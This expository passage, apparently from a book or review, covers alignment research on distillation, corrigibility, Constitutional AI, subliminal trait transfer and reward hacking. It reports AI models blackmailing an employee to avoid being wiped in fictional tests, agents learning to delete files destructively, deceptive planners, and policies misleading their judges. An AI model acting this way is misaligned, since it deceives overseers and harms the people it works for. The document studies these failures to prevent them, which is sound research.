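Over many rounds, steady correction would limit errors in the same way as fresh human labels do. For example, if each round of copying adds 1 unit of error and correction removes 20% of the error already there, the total levels off at 5 units. But imperfect copying could also make a model less receptive to correction. Suppose a model stops responding to correction once its error exceeds 10 units. If correction removes 20% of the existing error at first, and that share shrinks by a tenth each round, the error passes 10 units in the seventeenth round,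 although no single round does much damage.

A sudden failure could have the same result. If each round has a 1% chance of producing a model that refuses correction, the chance of getting through 70 rounds safely is just under half.

Christiano acknowledges this second danger in his essay. He writes that learned corrigibility does not protect against failures of reliability, and that some small changes would push a system out of the safe region. Worst-case training is meant to prevent such failures. The gradual loss of corrigibility is harder to dismiss, because the correction process depends on the trait that copying may damage. Christiano is optimistic mainly because he expects corrigibility to be easy to learn. Recognising that a plan would mislead someone is easier than devising the plan, and he expects models to get better at recognising such plans as they become more capable.

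Yudkowsky thinks deference is an unnatural form of reasoning and therefore hard to learn. He compares it to believing that 51 is a prime number. A superintelligence could in principle hold that belief and reason well about everything else, but people would be unlikely to produce such a superintelligence by labelling examples. He expects deference that seems stable in a weak model to break down as the model becomes more intelligent and re-examines how it thinks. He also expects training to leave "weird squiggles", meaning strange behaviour on inputs that look ordinary.

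Christiano replied that a method can take a lot of effort at first and then keep working at larger scales, as encryption does with longer keys. He thought there was at least a one in three chance that AI alignment was like this, and took Yudkowsky to be over 90% confident that it was not.

Christiano also offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, lists possible obstacles, including that amplification might make errors worse or fail to preserve corrigibility. Wei Dai won half the money, largely for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces.

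Later work tried to design corrigibility into the goal itself. An AI with a partly learned goal may have reason to resist further training. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes asking the AI to predict the reward it would receive if it could prevent an update without penalty, then giving it that predicted reward when it accepts the update, so that it gains nothing by resisting. The method can also extend to new agents that the AI creates, which is the case Christiano's argument depends on. In experiments in two simple grid worlds, an AI learned such goals and behaved as intended. These results do not show that the property would survive repeated copying in language models.

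### Models with goals of their own

A model can reproduce all its training data without being a duller version of the person it copies. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues argued that a model might learn a goal of its own that differs from its training target. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, restate the argument for a model trained to imitate people:

1. Two models could predict human actions equally well. One simulates the person, while the other contains a planner with its own goal.
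2. The planner realises that it is in training, and that training will change it if it imitates badly.
3. It imitates well until deployment, then pursues its own goal.

Developers could not tell the two models apart by how well they copied. But Cohen and Hutter point out that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that such deception could happen, and drew their examples from reinforcement learning.

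Cohen and Hutter think a good imitator is very unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained complete control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. A model that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any human and easy to tell apart from one.

Cohen and Hutter then answer several arguments that something inside the imitator might take over. One argument is that imitating people requires an ability to plan, and that good planners seek power. They reply that a model can predict what someone will do by working out a plan, without carrying the plan out. For example, part of the model can work out which emails someone would send to order computer parts without sending any emails or obtaining any parts.

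Another argument is that "achieve this goal as well as possible" may be a simpler rule to learn than "achieve it as a person would". They answer that the training data is full of people acting imperfectly, so a model that copied people in most situations and acted optimally in a few would be more complicated.

They make two objections to the deceptive planner. First, the planner has only ever affected the model's own computation, so it has little reason to believe that its choices will later matter in the outside world. Second, the model must already contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner's only useful contribution is to approve that part's answer, which they say a rock could do. Training should therefore replace the planner or put its parameters to better use, and the planner cannot prevent this by choosing whether to approve.

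The argument is strongest for a model that closely imitates one ordinary person. It applies less to the Rubik's Cube program, whose hidden side effect might not look unusual to anyone. Amplified overseers are also meant to do things that no single person could, so developers cannot simply ask whether a person would have behaved the same way.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem from models trained only to predict at 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024. He was more concerned about reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as running a company, because it rewards gathering resources and influence. A model that developed long-term goals this way might fake good behaviour to protect them. In early 2024 he had given this threat a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and he still considered it the most serious.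 He thought it had not yet really appeared, because developers had done little training of that kind.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Yudkowsky's question was about copies of people, but distillation usually copies another model. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire its teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits, which they called *subliminal learning*.

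Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and trained a student model on 10,000 of the teacher's answers. They trained a second student on numbers from a model that had not been given the instruction, then asked both students for their favourite animal.

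The original finding held for Qwen2.5-7B, although students chose a few animals less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them. The effect was larger with politicians. A Qwen student gave Donald Trump as its answer about 78% of the time after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for the other student. The effect was smaller in Gemma, a Google model, and almost absent in Ministral. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the numbers of a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones, it did barely better than chance.

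Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$, and let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on some text respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs, measured by squared error, changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

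$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top}J\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Whatever the text is about, the student therefore usually moves towards the teacher's change and never away from it. This does not determine which traits transfer or how strongly. The argument applies only if the two models start from the same weights.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the preference for owls did not pass between models with different bases, such as from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared base is not necessary but makes a large difference. They used small Pythia models and measured how much more likely the student became to name the teacher's favourite animal. The table shows how often a student exceeded every control student, and the typical increase in those cases.

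| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar difference between larger models. After training on one million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. Ordinary language can carry traits between model families more easily than numbers can.

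Tang and colleagues also found that preferences pass from teacher to student in on-policy distillation, even though the student writes the text. A method that reduces compounding errors can therefore still transmit unwanted traits.

The traits can be more complex than simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that a model could win only by cheating. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so on 23.5% of such prompts and never on prompts with men's names, although the student's training data contained neither names nor French. Students always showed the trait less strongly than their teachers, and some transfers required training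 on the teacher's probabilities instead of just its answers.

Removing suspicious training examples may not stop a student model from acquiring its teacher's unsafe behavior. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher agent to prefer deleting files and accounts, then recorded it on 400 tasks that did not call for deletion. They discarded every recording that contained words such as "remove" or "clean", which in some runs left fewer than a third of the recordings. The student trained on the rest still chose a destructive action first on 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. Comparison with a control student showed that part of the increase came from distillation in general, but that part disappeared when agents could investigate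 before acting. In that setting, the teacher's student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for the original model. Having an AI auditor check the training examples did not prevent the transfer either.

Subliminal learning makes a student more like its teacher, so it is not a copying error. It passes a fault in the overseer on to the trained model through data that looks clean. This is a problem for any plan that relies on inspecting the overseer's answers, and it strengthens Christiano's case for looking inside the model. Using a different base model for the student would weaken the effect, but in iterated amplification the overseer contains copies of the model it trains, so they share a base by design. Changing the training may be more practical. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that limiting how far training moves the student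 towards a hidden trait suppressed the transfer and preserved performance on the intended task.

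## Training a model to follow written principles without being shown them

Developers can strengthen a model's judgement by putting written principles in its prompt and letting it reason about how those principles apply to the case at hand. The model, the principles and the time to reason together form an amplified overseer.

Putting a full set of rules in the prompt makes every answer slower and more expensive, and the model may still miss the rule that matters. Developers therefore train a model to behave as the overseer does, but without the rules in its prompt. The training gap is whatever good behaviour of the overseer the trained model fails to reproduce.

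### Constitutional AI

Anthropic researchers used this approach to train a harmless chatbot without asking people to label harmful answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 principles and began with a model that had learned from human ratings only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. In the first stage, a new model learned by copying:

1. The helpful model answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer. When a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app.
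2. The researchers picked a principle at random and told the model to criticise its answer in light of it. The model wrote that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The model revised its answer, this time advising against the hack.
4. The model repeated the second and third steps until it had written four revisions.
5. The new model trained to give the revised answers directly.

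The researchers did this for about 183,000 prompts. They also added ordinary helpful answers to the training data so the new model would stay useful.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate model read one of the principles and chose the less harmful answer. A *preference model*, a learned judge like the reward model in the book experiment, was trained to predict these choices along with human choices about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trained the new model to write answers that the preference model scored highly.

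The researchers trained the preference model on the separate model's probabilities, which worked much better than using only its choices. For example, if the separate model gave the first answer a 70% chance of being less harmful, the training target was 70%. But when the separate model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%. The researchers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

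Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 pairs of answers, about half of them written to be harder than an earlier set, and asked which answer was more helpful, honest or harmless. Large models were significantly more accurate when they reasoned before choosing, and averaging over five attempts improved accuracy a little more.

Crowdworkers then compared the chatbots in conversation. They found the chatbot from the second stage significantly more harmless than one trained on human labels of harm. The model from the first stage was more harmful than either, so copying the revisions was not enough by itself. The comparison with human labels was somewhat unfair, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, while many of the older human labels had favored evasive answers.

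It is also unclear how much the chatbot learned from the text itself. Using more principles made the revised answers more varied but did not noticeably improve their harmlessness scores. Large models did about as well when they revised their answers without criticizing them first. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from what the model had already learned about harm, with the principles mainly prompting it to apply that knowledge.

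### Moving the text from the prompt into the weights

*Context distillation* is a simpler way to do this. A model answers many prompts with the text in view, and a copy of the model trains to give the same answers without it. Let $c$ be the text, $x$ a prompt and $y$ an answer. If $p_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $p_\theta$ the trained model's, training minimises the average over prompts of

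$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid c, x)}\left[\log p_0(y \mid c, x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

This quantity is zero only when the trained copy gives every answer the same probability as the original model does when shown the text. Suppose a text on honesty raises the original model's chance of admitting it doesn't know something from 40% to 90%. Training then moves the copy's chance from 40% towards 90%, although the copy never sees the text.

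Bai and colleagues had used context distillation to prepare their earlier chatbots. They left it out of *Constitutional AI* because reinforcement learning improved the models so much more that the extra step added little.

OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, also distils the reasoning. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes it as the first method to use context distillation to produce detailed reasoning about safety rules. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, explain the steps:

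1. Developers sort prompts into categories, such as self-harm or privacy, and write a policy for each category.
2. A reasoning model reads a prompt and the relevant policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. A reward model filters out poor examples.
4. Developers delete the policy from each remaining example, and a model trains to produce the reasoning and answer from the prompt alone.
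5. Reinforcement learning with a reward model often follows.

Unlike the other methods in the table, deliberative alignment teaches the model to keep reasoning about the policies after deployment. The trained model has to work out which policy applies and remember what it requires.

| Method | What reads the text | What the next model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, first stage | The model that revises answers | The request and the revised answers |
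| Constitutional AI, second stage | The model that compares answers | The request, both answers and the probability for each |
| Context distillation | The model that writes answers | The request and the answer |
| Deliberative alignment | The model that writes reasoning and answers | The request, the reasoning and the answer |

In the second stage of Constitutional AI, the preference model learns from the comparisons, and the chatbot then learns from the preference model. A mistake at either step can widen the gap.

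### Measuring what the model lost

The most direct way to measure the gap is to compare the trained model without the written principles to a model that is shown them, either the original model, which served as the overseer, or the trained model itself. If the trained model behaves better when shown the principles, they contain something useful that training did not put into its weights.

The comparison should cover both familiar and unfamiliar cases. Suppose that before training, a model misbehaves in 30% of cases without the written principles and 5% with them. After training, it misbehaves without the principles in 6% of cases like those in the training data and 20% of cases unlike them. Measured against the 5% rate, the gap is 1 percentage point on familiar cases and 15 on unfamiliar ones.

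The gap can differ this much because the model is trained to match the overseer only on the training prompts, and several rules may fit those prompts equally well. Suppose the principles tell a model to ask before doing anything irreversible, but every training example is about deleting files. The model may learn only to ask before deleting files. With the principles in its prompt, it could apply the general rule to a bank transfer.

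Pathmanathan and Huang measured a different gap, between teachers and students that were separate models. They trained six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the reasoning of seven teachers, then tested them with prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful answers for the training data, but their students were not reliably safer. Students of different teachers still differed after reinforcement learning.

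These results do not show how much removing the policy matters, because the student's size and design affected them too. The choice of teacher also affected other abilities. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its performance on mathematics and general knowledge after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

The trained students' failures were inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, and the students answered safely more than half the time on many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer. The student's internal state was also most similar to that of the same model before training when it gave unsafe answers. They conclude that the student can learn to reason about safety and still fall back on its old behaviour.

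They used this similarity to choose, from each set of eight answers, the one least like the original model's. This reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% across three benchmarks, and by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning. But before reinforcement learning, the method also lowered mathematics scores by 8% and general knowledge scores by 11%. Generating eight answers also uses some of the compute that distillation was meant to save.

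### Fictional dilemmas and good advice

Anthropic's models also seemed to fall back on old behaviour when their safety training did not cover a situation. In 2025 the company tested models on fictional dilemmas in which they worked as agents and could act without approval. In one, a model with the goal of serving American interests learns from company emails that it is about to be wiped and that Kyle, the employee in charge, is having an affair. It can blackmail Kyle to stop the wipe. Other dilemmas give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

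Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of attempts, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short account of later work on the problem. The full account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training. Most of that training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model did not use tools. The researchers think the model treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like the AIs in science fiction. In a test based on cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

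Kutasov and colleagues then trained Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it took the unethical option, averaged over dilemmas involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone. Sonnet 4 had finished its initial training before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so it could not have read about them.

| Training examples | Size, tokens | Took the unethical option |
|---|---:|---:|
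| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, answered with extra instructions | 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |

For the first set, Claude generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, and an AI judge removed every answer in which the model took the unethical option. After training on the remaining answers, Sonnet 4 still took the unethical option 15% of the time. Its training data contained almost no bad behaviour, so the model made a large error in copying that behaviour, even on dilemmas similar to those it was trained on.

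Kutasov and colleagues got much better results with context distillation, in which they added instructions to the prompt when generating the answers, then removed them before training. The best instructions told the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The model behaved well in the examples with or without these instructions, but with them it wrote more about its ethical obligations. The researchers conclude that a model learns more from seeing the reasons for good behaviour than from seeing the behaviour alone.

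The researchers also tried an opposing instruction, which told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. They placed it before examples of good behaviour during training, and learning to behave well despite it reduced misbehaviour even further.

In the advice set, the user rather than the AI faces the dilemma. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act on a larger share of the network without human approval. Claude suggests ways to respond faster but declines to pick a threshold, because the people responsible for the grid should decide that together.

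To write these examples, Claude first generated a scenario from part of Anthropic's *constitution*, a document on how Claude should behave and why, and improved the user's message. It then answered the message with part of the constitution in its prompt. Finally, a fresh copy of Claude read the conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to follow that section more closely.

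The final rewrite was by far the most important step. Without it, Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 19% of the time, barely less than with no training, even though Claude could see the text when it wrote the first answers. Skipping the improvement to the user's message raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. In this experiment, strengthening the overseer with a final rewrite made the trained model much better.

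### Why the audits gave a different result

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, with either the small or the large set. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure.

The same thing happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. It was trained on synthetic dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

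In every synthetic dilemma, the AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. A model could do well by learning to recognise this setup and refuse the unethical option, without learning how to behave elsewhere. The advice examples covered different situations and explained why one choice was better than another. A model trained on them had to apply what it had learned to its own actions to do well on the test.

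Training on the test can therefore do harm, because the score improves and developers can no longer use the test to detect a problem that may still exist in other situations.

The experiment does not show that advice is a better subject for training than the dilemmas themselves, because Claude also wrote the two sets of answers differently, and only the advice set had the final rewrite. Without that step, the advice set did much worse on the test than the dilemmas answered with extra instructions, but it was also only a tenth of the size. Rewriting the dilemma answers in the same way would make the comparison fairer. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

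The test results for later models also need careful interpretation. According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar dilemmas, so their scores are weak evidence that they behave well in general. Opus 4.5 and later models had no such training, but their training data may have included descriptions of the test, which Anthropic had published by then.

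### Teaching the principles as facts

A model can also learn what the principles are before it learns to apply them. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write documents about its constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Claude also wrote stories about AIs that behaved well, none of them about blackmail or the other test cases. The researchers then trained a model on the documents and stories, and afterward on ordinary conversations.

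Training on a large, carefully made set of documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding more documents kept helping up to the largest amount tested, about 350 million tokens. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, but the researchers do not know whether those themes mattered or whether any story about a kind AI would have worked.

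Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from conversations about the same material. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents and learns how to use those facts from conversations. A model that learns new facts only from conversations in which an assistant states them may also learn that the assistant makes things up.

The researchers found some evidence that models learned to follow the constitution rather than only memorise it. Models that recalled more of it also agreed with it more when answering open questions about values, and resorted to blackmail less often. However, models, even Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what they believe than when asked what Claude believes, so knowing the principles did not guarantee that a model treated them as its own.

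The benefits of training on documents about the constitution also lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three of four versions of a Haiku-class model on these documents, then trained all four with rewards for being harmless.

Varied reward training helped too. The researchers took conversations containing harmful requests and added more complicated instructions and descriptions of tools. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the fictional dilemmas improved faster than with the original conversations. The improvement was small but statistically significant.

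### How far trained principles carry over

Seven months later, another Anthropic team was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

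This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training on similar dilemmas clearly generalised poorly, and Kutasov and colleagues found the better methods only after trying many sets of examples. They used the fictional dilemmas to choose between these sets, so the best scores may overstate how well the methods would do on a new test. The audit is stronger evidence, but it also covers a limited range of situations, and the researchers say it cannot rule out cases in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

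Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes written reasoning less useful for checking whether a model is applying its principles, a check one might hope to make after deliberative alignment. His team is therefore developing ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

Other results from 2026 are more encouraging. In May, Anthropic researchers reported in *Model Spec Midtraining* that alignment training generalises better if a model first learns the content of the document that describes its intended behaviour. This supports teaching a model principles as facts before training it to act on them.

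Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that even training aimed at particular tests can carry over beyond those tests. They gave Claude agents ten problems to fix, including deception and flattery. Working on one problem at a time, the agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve a model's scores on several benchmarks for that problem. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three such benchmarks for privacy violations.

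The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents were not training models to follow a written text, so these results do not measure the gap left by removing such a text. But they show that direct training need not be as narrow as it was with the fictional dilemmas. Using several benchmarks may have helped, since a trick that works on one is less likely to work on all.

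Kutasov and colleagues do not expect better examples and documents to stop a model from learning to exploit mistakes in its reward when training encourages it. They say developers still need a way to make rewards agree with the constitution.

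## Training against a judge copied from a stronger judge

Reinforcement learning needs a verdict on every answer the policy tries, and an amplified overseer is usually too slow or expensive to give them all. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained small policies for 300 steps with 256 answers at each step, so each run needed 76,800 verdicts. In Jain and colleagues' sentence-checking experiment, each verdict took 13 minutes of human work. At that rate, one run would take about eight years of full-time work.

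Developers instead use a judge that takes fewer resources to run and is trained to predict the overseer's verdicts, like the reward model in the book experiment and the preference model in Constitutional AI. If this judge copies the overseer poorly, training may lead to *reward hacking*, where the model gains reward through the judge's mistakes while the real quality of its work stays flat or falls.

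### A gold judge in place of people

To measure reward hacking, researchers need to know the real quality of a great many answers, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a model in place of people. Their design has three parts:

- The *gold judge*, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, defines which answers are good.
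- The *proxy judge*, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learns to predict which of two answers the gold judge prefers. The researchers generated 100,000 such comparisons and kept a tenth of them for testing.
- The policy, usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, tries to score highly with the proxy judge.

The researchers use the gold judge's scores only to check whether the policy's answers are getting better, not to optimise the policy.

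They optimised against the proxy in two ways: reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it rates highest. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but a larger $n$ makes it more likely that the answers include one the proxy overrates.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy chose "A sponge" from 10 answers, but from 100 it chose an answer about a tornado. The proxy scored the tornado answer at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23, while the gold judge scored them at −0.34 and 0.48. From 30,000 answers, the proxy chose one about a pothole, which the gold judge scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold judge also makes mistakes, but the experiment cannot detect them because it defines the gold judge's verdicts as correct.

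### Two formulas for overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the policy with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original policy gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after optimisation, the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_0(y)\right].$$

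The KL divergence is zero if the policy has not changed. If the original policy gave some answer 1% of the time and the new one always gives it, the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, the researchers used the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the original policy's average gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

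$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

$a$ measures how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $b$ measures how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The researchers estimated both from data separately for each method.

The slope of the first formula is $a - 2bd$, so the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$, where it equals $a^2/4b$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gold score is then 0.90 with 10 answers, 1.25 with 1,400 and 1.16 with 60,000. Beyond the peak, choosing from more answers lowers the gold score, although the proxy's score keeps rising.

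The second formula peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the peak is at a $d$ of about 4.5, where the gold score is about 1.8. The formula probably fails close to the starting policy, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

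Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and $b$ changed smoothly with proxy size, so developers could predict how well a larger proxy would do. More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference.

Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tested only these two sizes. Reinforcement learning also increased KL divergence much more than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

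### Why the gold score falls

Part of the problem is that selecting for a noisy score also selects for noise. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. If an answer's proxy score is $x$ points above average, its expected true quality is above average by

$$x \cdot \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}.$$

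If quality and error vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real. The real gain therefore grows whenever the apparent gain does, so this kind of noise could slow the improvement without reversing it.

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself, and optimisation will then produce answers that are far too long.

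The researchers also warned that their formulas might fail for policies that can actively manipulate the judge, which their own models were too weak to do.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the design with much more capable models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples to predict these scores.

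Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others were first trained to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and score, then rewarded for scoring close to it. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

Most policies trained against judges that scored immediately eventually earned the maximum reward of 9, while their scores from the gold judge fell sharply. Larger judges raised the peak gold-judge score and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

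Policies trained with the larger reasoning judges appeared to do much better. Their gold scores improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose quickly. But when the researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies, they found that it had learned to mislead the gold judge instead of doing what users asked. The gold judge's instructions already included giving very low scores to answers designed to get high ones. The researchers tried several stronger warnings, but the gold judge still failed to detect these answers.

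The same policy also misled a judge it had never trained with. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The policy has 8 billion parameters, and this result placed it above several leading models of 2025. It scored lower on the benchmark's technical questions, at 39%. Another policy, whose training judge compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time, reached 86% on those questions, also by misleading the judge.

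### Why a high gold score proved little

The gold judge provided the labels for training the copied judge and also scored the final test. Its scores can show that a policy has exploited a mistake only the copied judge makes, but not a mistake both judges make.

Suppose both judges give an honest answer the 6 it deserves. A second answer is worthless, but the copied judge gives it a 9 while the gold judge gives it a 1. A third answer is also worthless, and both judges give it a 9. If the policy settles on the second answer, the researchers notice the low gold score. If they then improve the copied judge until it rejects the second answer, the policy moves to the third, and the gold score rises from 1 to 9 even though the new answer is also worthless.

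The reasoning judges had probably copied the gold judge's reasoning closely enough to share its weaknesses, so a policy that misled them also misled the gold judge. This would explain why the training gap looked small, since the experiment measured it against an overseer with the same weaknesses. KataGo's search and network also shared a weakness, but the rules of Go determine who wins, so KataGo's losses revealed it. With the judges, people had to read the policy's answers to find the problem.

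Agreement on ordinary answers was a poor guide to what would happen in training, as the table shows.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | What the gold scores showed |
|---|---:|---|
| 14 billion parameters, immediate score | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| The same, with written criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Strong performance |
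| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Strong performance |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from reward alone | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from reward alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

The two judges with 4 billion parameters differed by less than a point in agreement, but the policies trained against them got very different gold scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge, where "effective" means only that the resulting policy scores well with the gold judge.

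The written criteria were meant to provide the same benefit with less computation. The gold judge read each request and listed what a good answer should contain, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used the list when scoring. This gave it the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained against it still hacked it. The agreement test used answers from ordinary models, and optimisation soon produced answers of a different kind. The judge also had to apply the criteria without reasoning about them.

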